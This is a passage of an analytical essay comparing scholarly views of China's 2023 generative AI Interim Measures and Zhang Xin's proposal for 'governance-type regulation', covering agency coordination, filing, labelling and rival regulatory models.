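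Abiri and Huang list "governance regulation" among the alternatives that the draft's critics promoted, and cite Zhang Xin's 2023 article for the idea. Their citation links Zhang's proposal to the debate but does not show that Zhang commented on the draft. They also report criticism from Xu Ke, who teaches at the same university as Zhang and argued that rules for online content are the wrong tool for a general technology.

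Politics may have mattered as much as the objections. On 28 April, while the consultation was open, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to general AI, an environment that favours innovation, and the prevention of risks. The official questions and answers on the Measures quote that line and list carrying out the leadership's instructions as the first reason for the rules. Kawashima thinks the Politburo was probably responding to the draft, and infers that the pro-development side of the government pushed back against the CAC. The six extra signatories and Article 16 fit this account, but it remains an inference about private negotiations. Kawashima places the whole shift before 23 May, but the order does not say when the other six bodies agreed, so some bargaining could have come later.

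### Did innovation or control gain?

Kawashima, Angela Huyue Zhang, and Abiri and Huang reach different answers partly because they compare the Measures with different things. Kawashima compares them with the draft and finds a sharp turn towards innovation. Angela Huyue Zhang also compares them with Western regulation and finds China lenient. Abiri and Huang compare them with the years when China tolerated internet companies that tested the limits of the law, and find them cautious. Companies that feared the April 2023 draft had good reason to be relieved in July, but they still had more duties than they had in March, before the draft.

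The Measures left ample room for political control through security assessment, the socialist values clause and providers' liability for content, so Kawashima treats them as the current balance between competing interests in the Party and government rather than a simple win for innovation. The same pattern appears in Chinese competition policy, where regulators cracked down on internet platforms in 2020 and 2021 and eased off as the economy weakened in 2022.

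Angela Huyue Zhang bases her argument less on individual duties than on her view that China's leadership often uses laws to show officials, courts and investors what it wants. The crackdown had wiped more than a trillion dollars off the value of Chinese technology companies, and youth unemployment passed 20 per cent in June 2023, so the government needed to restore confidence. She thinks the Measures signalled to investors that supporters of AI development were now the stronger side, and she expects them to discourage agencies and courts from being strict. The Measures mostly restate existing law and give the public very little protection. For example, they forbid infringing intellectual property in training but do not define infringement.

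This leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, but she warns that it could also leave the rules lagging behind the technology until an accident exposes the gap. She expects the leadership to act decisively once a danger is obvious, but many AI risks are still speculative, and by the time they are clear it may be too late to reverse the harm. She expects control of political content to stay strict despite the leniency elsewhere.

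Abiri and Huang disagree with her about the government's aim. They argue that China is deliberately slowing generative AI for internal political reasons, and they welcome this because it could ease an international race in which countries neglect safety. They cite the burden on providers and a leadership statement that mentions risk. Kawashima reads the same kind of statement as encouragement because it puts development and innovation first. Abiri and Huang admit that the regulators softened the draft substantially. Heavy duties can show that the government accepted some delay in exchange for control, but not that it wanted delay, and the promotional clauses are hard to reconcile with that aim. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, which Kawashima mentions, also counts against a marked slowdown, since observers rated the Chinese model as comparable to OpenAI's o1.

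They also disagree about what "effective measures" means. Angela Huyue Zhang thinks that providers now need only take appropriate steps and exercise due diligence, a standard close to negligence. Sun and Zeng likewise see a shift from guaranteeing a result to making an effort. Abiri and Huang reply that Chinese law usually judges effectiveness by the outcome, so a company that tried hard and failed could still be liable. Their main example is a law on noise pollution, but the clause they quote does not mention how to judge effectiveness. The change from "guarantee" to "improve" supports the more lenient reading for accuracy and data quality, but not for the political content that Article 4 prohibits outright.

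Zou and Zhang, who wrote on China's approach to large language models, think the Measures leave this tension between development and security unresolved. The Measures give providers the duties of both a content producer and a platform, and they treat the developer of a base model the same as a company that builds an app on it. Zou and Zhang defend some of these duties because training shapes what a model produces. But they want lighter treatment for base-model developers and a "safe harbour", a rule that exempts a provider from liability if it has taken specified precautions. Under that rule, the Hangzhou company could know before launch which precautions would protect it if its chatbot later praised an attack.

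## What is governance-type regulation, and how far has China moved towards it?

Zhang's remedy concerns how the state regulates rather than which systems it should regulate next. The Chinese term, 治理型监管, combines 监管, supervision by an authority that can give orders and punish, with 治理, governance. Governance also includes what companies, professional bodies and users do to keep a technology in order. The state stays in charge but shares the work with these groups.

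Zhang's 2023 abstract gives governance-type regulation three features: regulatory power that is open to collaboration, a combination of regulatory methods, and measures that are compatible with one another. It does not assign tasks to particular agencies or companies, or match each feature to a fault in existing rules. The assignments and matches below are reconstructed from Zhang's diagnosis, and Zhang might have made them differently.

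### What each feature would change

Open collaboration is meant to address the problem that no single body knows enough. In the invented hospital case, Firm A knew the base model, Firm B knew the adapted one and the hospital knew its patients, while the CAC has no special knowledge of drugs. If power were shared, the CAC could keep the public register and pass medical complaints to the health authorities. Firm A would have to tell Firm B what the model does badly, and the hospital would report injuries to both firms. "Open collaboration" could mean only that agencies cooperate with each other, or it could mean that companies and outside experts also help to write and apply the rules. The word "open" favours the wider reading, since agencies can coordinate in private.

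The call to combine methods is a response to the weakness of relying on one starting point, whether risk, the regulated party or the field of use. A regulator would use pre-launch tests, registration, technical standards, incident reports and penalties together, using the results of one to inform the next. For example, if Firm B's tests showed that patients asked its booking assistant about drugs, Firm B would add medical advice to the registered uses, which would bring in the health authorities.

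Compatibility would require rule-makers to use the same roles and definitions across regulations, and regulators to accept each other's assessments. Without shared definitions, a firm that adapts a model may count as a supplier under one regulation and a provider under another, with different duties. Zhang may also have had compatibility between countries in mind, because in the abstract the proposal directly follows a comparison of the EU, China and the United States.

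### Zhang's later remarks

Zhang later wanted a framework that fits the AI value chain, which makes the proposal more specific. This single remark suggests, but does not state, that each organization should be responsible for the stage it controls: Firm A for training, Firm B for adaptation and the hospital for use.

In the Yang and Liu interview, Zhang made three forecasts about global governance. She expected more binding law, because few people still thought self-regulation by AI companies was enough. She also expected "smart regulation", in which regulators use AI to regulate AI. Finally, she expected global governance to take more account of developing countries, with China playing a significant part. She worried that because rich countries have the most advanced applications, workers in poorer ones could lose their jobs to AI without sharing in the gains.

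The forecast of more binding law has held up well in China. In 2025, regulators issued rules on labelling AI content and on facial recognition, and required approval for software updates to automated driving systems. South Korea passed a general AI law at the start of that year, but Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), in *分布式AI治理* ("Distributed AI governance"), reports that Korean politicians and companies soon pressed for revisions. Developing countries have obtained statements more easily than institutions. Sixty-one countries signed a declaration on inclusive AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but Jiang sees no real progress on the UN secretary-general's 2023 proposal for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

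Smart regulation is harder to judge. Sheng Xiaobao, Liu Jinming and Yao Qian (2026), in *基于行政执法责任界分的生成式人工智能内容安全监管研究* ("Generative AI content-safety regulation based on the division of enforcement responsibility"), want software to screen AI-generated content before human reviewers examine the riskiest items. The three, who work at a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, report that detection tools make markedly more mistakes as fakes improve, and that local offices lack skilled staff. They warn regulators to keep control of key tools obtained from companies, so that enforcement does not depend on a supplier.

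### Do the regulators collaborate?

Joint rule-making was already normal in China before Zhang's article came out. Four bodies had issued the recommendation provisions, and three had issued the deep-synthesis provisions. Seven bodies issued the Interim Measures, but this is no sign of Zhang's influence, and although it looks like a move towards shared power, it shows only which bodies agreed to the text.

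Some experts expected a deeper change. Science and Technology Daily's *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (2023) quotes Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University, who thought regulators were adopting a more flexible method. Another expert, Yin, expected the government to work with providers. Both spoke in August 2023, about two weeks after the Measures took effect.

Ling and Ma (2025) think the arrangement works. They describe a "matrix" in which the CAC leads and fills gaps while specialist regulators keep their own fields. For example, the central bank oversees credit-scoring algorithms and the drug regulator oversees medical AI. They find this faster and more coherent than the American system, which has no lead agency.

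Sheng and colleagues find the same arrangement confused. They say three bodies do most of the enforcement. The cyber police pursue crimes such as deepfake fraud, the CAC supervises content, and the industry ministry handles technical standards and company compliance. A false story written with AI can concern both the police and the CAC, and a company's use of data has to satisfy both the industry ministry's security standards and the CAC's content rules. These overlaps can lead to two investigations, or to none because each body leaves the case to another. The three also keep separate data and have no routine way to share it or to respond together in an emergency.

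Both accounts could be right, since Ling and Ma compare China with countries that coordinate less, while Sheng and colleagues compare it with a clean division of labour. Sheng and colleagues base their argument on overlapping remits and do not count cases that went wrong, so the size of the problem is unknown. Their employer has a stake in how duties are divided, but they propose a coordination office under the CAC's lead, rather than simply more police power. The office could direct enforcement resources across agencies, and a false story that spread beyond a set threshold would automatically trigger a joint response.

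There is less evidence of collaboration with companies. Jiang reports that in July 2025 sixteen firms, including Alibaba, Baidu and iFlytek, published what they had done under a set of AI safety commitments. Such commitments may reduce a regulator's work, but they give companies no formal role in its decisions.

### Do the methods work together?

China already used filing, security assessment, labels and penalties in 2023, and added the security requirements in February 2024. Jia Kai explains that ordinary regulation responds to harmful results, while an assessment makes the developer examine the process that could produce the harm, record the findings and adjust the product in time. Jia thinks this suits algorithms because their failures are often a matter of probability and hard to trace to one mistake.

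Jia compares three designs:

- Environmental impact assessment involves the public and compares alternatives. It is laborious, and full disclosure could expose trade secrets.
- The EU's data protection assessment relies on cooperation between company and regulator and lets the company decide whether to publish. With little outside scrutiny, the company may end up capturing the regulator.
- Canada has a list of more than 80 questions for automated systems that make government decisions. The answers produce a score, which places the system in one of four risk levels.

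The Chinese requirements most resemble the Canadian list. The company or an outside assessor marks each item as met, not met or not applicable. A list is a sensible way to begin when nobody has much experience, but it can miss dangers its writers did not foresee. Jia leaves open what regulators should do with the marks and how the assessment should connect with algorithm filing.

*生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025) ("The current state and future direction of generative AI algorithm filing") finds that the authorities do not fully carry out their filing duties, that the rules are incomplete and that supporting systems are missing. It recommends separate review standards for different kinds of algorithm, random inspections with published results, and a system for sharing filing data between agencies. It also recommends rating companies' creditworthiness and letting them file based on a written commitment.

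The same study recommends that the law confirm that the authority's task is to receive the documents and review the procedure. But practice may have moved beyond the written rules. According to Ling and Ma, a new generative AI service must pass a government review of its training data and potential effects, and several Chinese rules work as advance permits for high-risk AI. If they are right, the disclosure duty in the 2022 provisions is now part of something closer to a licence. A licence may protect the public better than a register, but it relies mostly on one decision before launch. The hospital chatbot could pass that check and then become dangerous with Firm A's next update.

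A regulatory sandbox would suit this problem because it lets companies test a product under supervision while some rules are relaxed. Firm B could learn what patients actually ask before a whole hospital used the chatbot. Luo and Hong, in *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI*, note that Chinese research on sandboxes has mostly concerned financial technology.

Zhang's phrase for this feature, 多元融合, means both variety and merging. China has variety, but the unsettled link between assessment and filing and the lack of shared filing data suggest that merging has not gone as far.

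### Do the rules fit together?

Labelling is the best evidence of compatibility. In 2025 China added separate labelling measures and supporting national standards to the labelling duties already in the deep-synthesis provisions and the Interim Measures. Zhang Linghan presents these rules as one line of development, with each building on the last. That development began before Zhang Xin's article.

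The legal roles fit together less well. Sheng and colleagues point out that the Interim Measures do not specify what the developer of a base model is responsible for, and that the Measures' connection with the deep-synthesis category of "technical supporter" is unclear. They add that the main rules do not settle the position of a user who steers a model towards harmful output with carefully chosen prompts. In *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径* ("Generative AI governance in the era of large models"), Qin Ruibiao (2024) finds that the Measures still rest on risk grading, platform responsibility and algorithmic transparency, which come from the period of traditional AI. Zhang Xin had said something similar about the earlier rules, and Qin applies it to the final text.

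In 2026 China added interim measures on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions. Zhang Linghan traces them to fears of emotional dependence, social isolation and manipulation. The services must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI and give vulnerable groups more protection. A companion app that also generates pictures would probably fall under these rules, the labelling measures and the 2023 Interim Measures. The duties have similar aims, but a small developer has to work out from three texts whether one notice can satisfy them all.

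Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists six areas of Chinese AI rules, from recommendation algorithms to human-like services, and explains that separate measures let regulators respond more quickly than a single comprehensive instrument. Zhang Linghan likewise praises a "small, fast and targeted approach". This speed makes it harder to keep the rules compatible, because drafters have to reconcile the definitions in each new text with the old ones.

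A general AI law could define the roles in one place. In April 2026 Zhang Linghan described China as moving towards such a law but still regulating through separate rules. Sun Xiaoxia wrote in the June 2026 essay in *Twenty-First Century* that China had stepped up its research on AI legislation and would go ahead with drafting. Sun would have the law vary by field, putting human judgement first in courts and schools, applying strict safety standards in medicine and driving, and giving media and industry more freedom to put efficiency first. Zhang Xin's third feature does not strictly require a general law, because separate rules could share common definitions of the roles. A general law would provide this feature only if it defined the roles clearly.

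### Three rival proposals

*Coupling Supervision of Generative Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Reflexive Law* draws on the theory that law cannot steer a complex field directly and should make the field examine and correct itself. Under this approach, which the paper calls "regulated autonomy", companies would run their own compliance systems and the state would supervise from outside. The paper also traces the technology from a protected experimental stage to a niche market and then to dominance, which suggests that regulation should change as the technology spreads. Zhang's abstract does not set out such stages. However, self-correction works best inside one organisation. A firm could run an excellent compliance system and still know nothing about the training data another firm used. Zhang's interest in the value chain addresses this problem more directly.

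Under Ling and Ma's "companion regulation", the state supervises companies and also guides and funds them in pursuit of national strategy. They took the name from companionate marriage and companion animals, and they stress closeness rather than equality, with the government staying in control. In their robotaxi example, several cities allowed trials, and Beijing later passed a regulation with safety requirements. In the hospital case, companion regulation might mean that the state helped pay for the chatbot's trial and later punished Firm B for the injury. Officials who have backed a product may be slow to punish its maker, and Zhang's three features don't require officials to do both. Zhang also recommends a model for the future, while Ling and Ma describe what they think China and Britain already do and decline to rank it against the alternatives.

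Jiang relies least on the state. Jiang argues that governments and international bodies have repeatedly agreed on AI principles but done little to carry them out, because the technology changes faster than they can write laws. The EU's AI Act took more than three years, and ChatGPT was released during that time. Jiang therefore wants many voluntary "compliance communities", in which companies, users and technical bodies agree on common rules and use technology to check that members follow them. The state would still punish serious abuse, require transparency and protect people who lose their work to AI.

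Jiang's best example is Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot. In early 2025 a new user agreement gave Tencent a permanent, irrevocable and free licence over whatever users uploaded and whatever the chatbot produced. Users protested, and between 1 and 5 March Tencent rewrote the terms three times, finally promising that it would not, by default, use their content to improve its models. By Jiang's account, the government said nothing. But those users could read the terms and move to another chatbot within minutes. A hospital patient cannot see that a model mishandles a drug combination, and cannot easily change hospitals. For such hidden faults, Zhang's plan to open up regulatory power seems more promising than one that mostly does without it.

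### Objections

Sharing power can leave nobody accountable. Sheng and colleagues already describe agencies that pass cases to one another, and adding companies could make this worse. Firm A, Firm B and the hospital might each tell the injured patient that someone else was at fault. The best reply is that people can work together on a task while only one of them is accountable for it. The law could name a lead regulator for each kind of harm and require one firm to compensate the patient first, then let it recover the money from whoever was at fault. The clearer remits that Sheng and colleagues propose are part of this solution. In the abstract, Zhang treats accountability as a core principle but does not explain how to preserve it when several bodies share power.

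The three features may also be too general to guide an official, since few reformers would argue for closed power or incompatible rules. China's principle of inclusive and prudent regulation, part of its national business regulations since January 2020, has a similar weakness. Liu Quan (2022) argues in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑* ("The rule-of-law logic of inclusive and prudent regulation") that the principle's flexibility can make regulation uncertain. Liu's remedies, all of which Zhang's model could use, are open decision-making, formal experiments, tolerance for mistakes made while innovating, and stronger supervision of the regulators themselves.

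In Zhang's defence, an abstract is bound to be more general than the sixteen-page article it summarises. The features also rule some things out. Compatibility is a reason not to have two unconnected schemes for the company behind a model, and combining methods is a reason not to have an assessment that leads to no further action. This defence is an inference from the features, and Zhang does not make it in the abstract.

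Collaboration is more limited on political content. In the 2023 consultation, the drafters relaxed the duty of accuracy after companies objected, but kept the political prohibitions. Chen and Xu, in *State, society, and market*, dispute the common view of Chinese AI governance as monolithic and state-driven, and content regulation is one of their two case studies. Even so, companies have no say over what the state prohibits, though they can suggest better filters and influence how the rules work in practice.

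A better reply is that much of what worries Zhang, including bias, data security and faults that spread between firms, has little to do with political speech. The state could therefore share power over these matters without loosening its control of content. Zhang does not make this argument in the abstract or the interview. The public-opinion test for filing and security assessment weakens it, because a chatbot that discusses the news still gets more scrutiny than one that gives dangerous medical advice, such as telling a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen.
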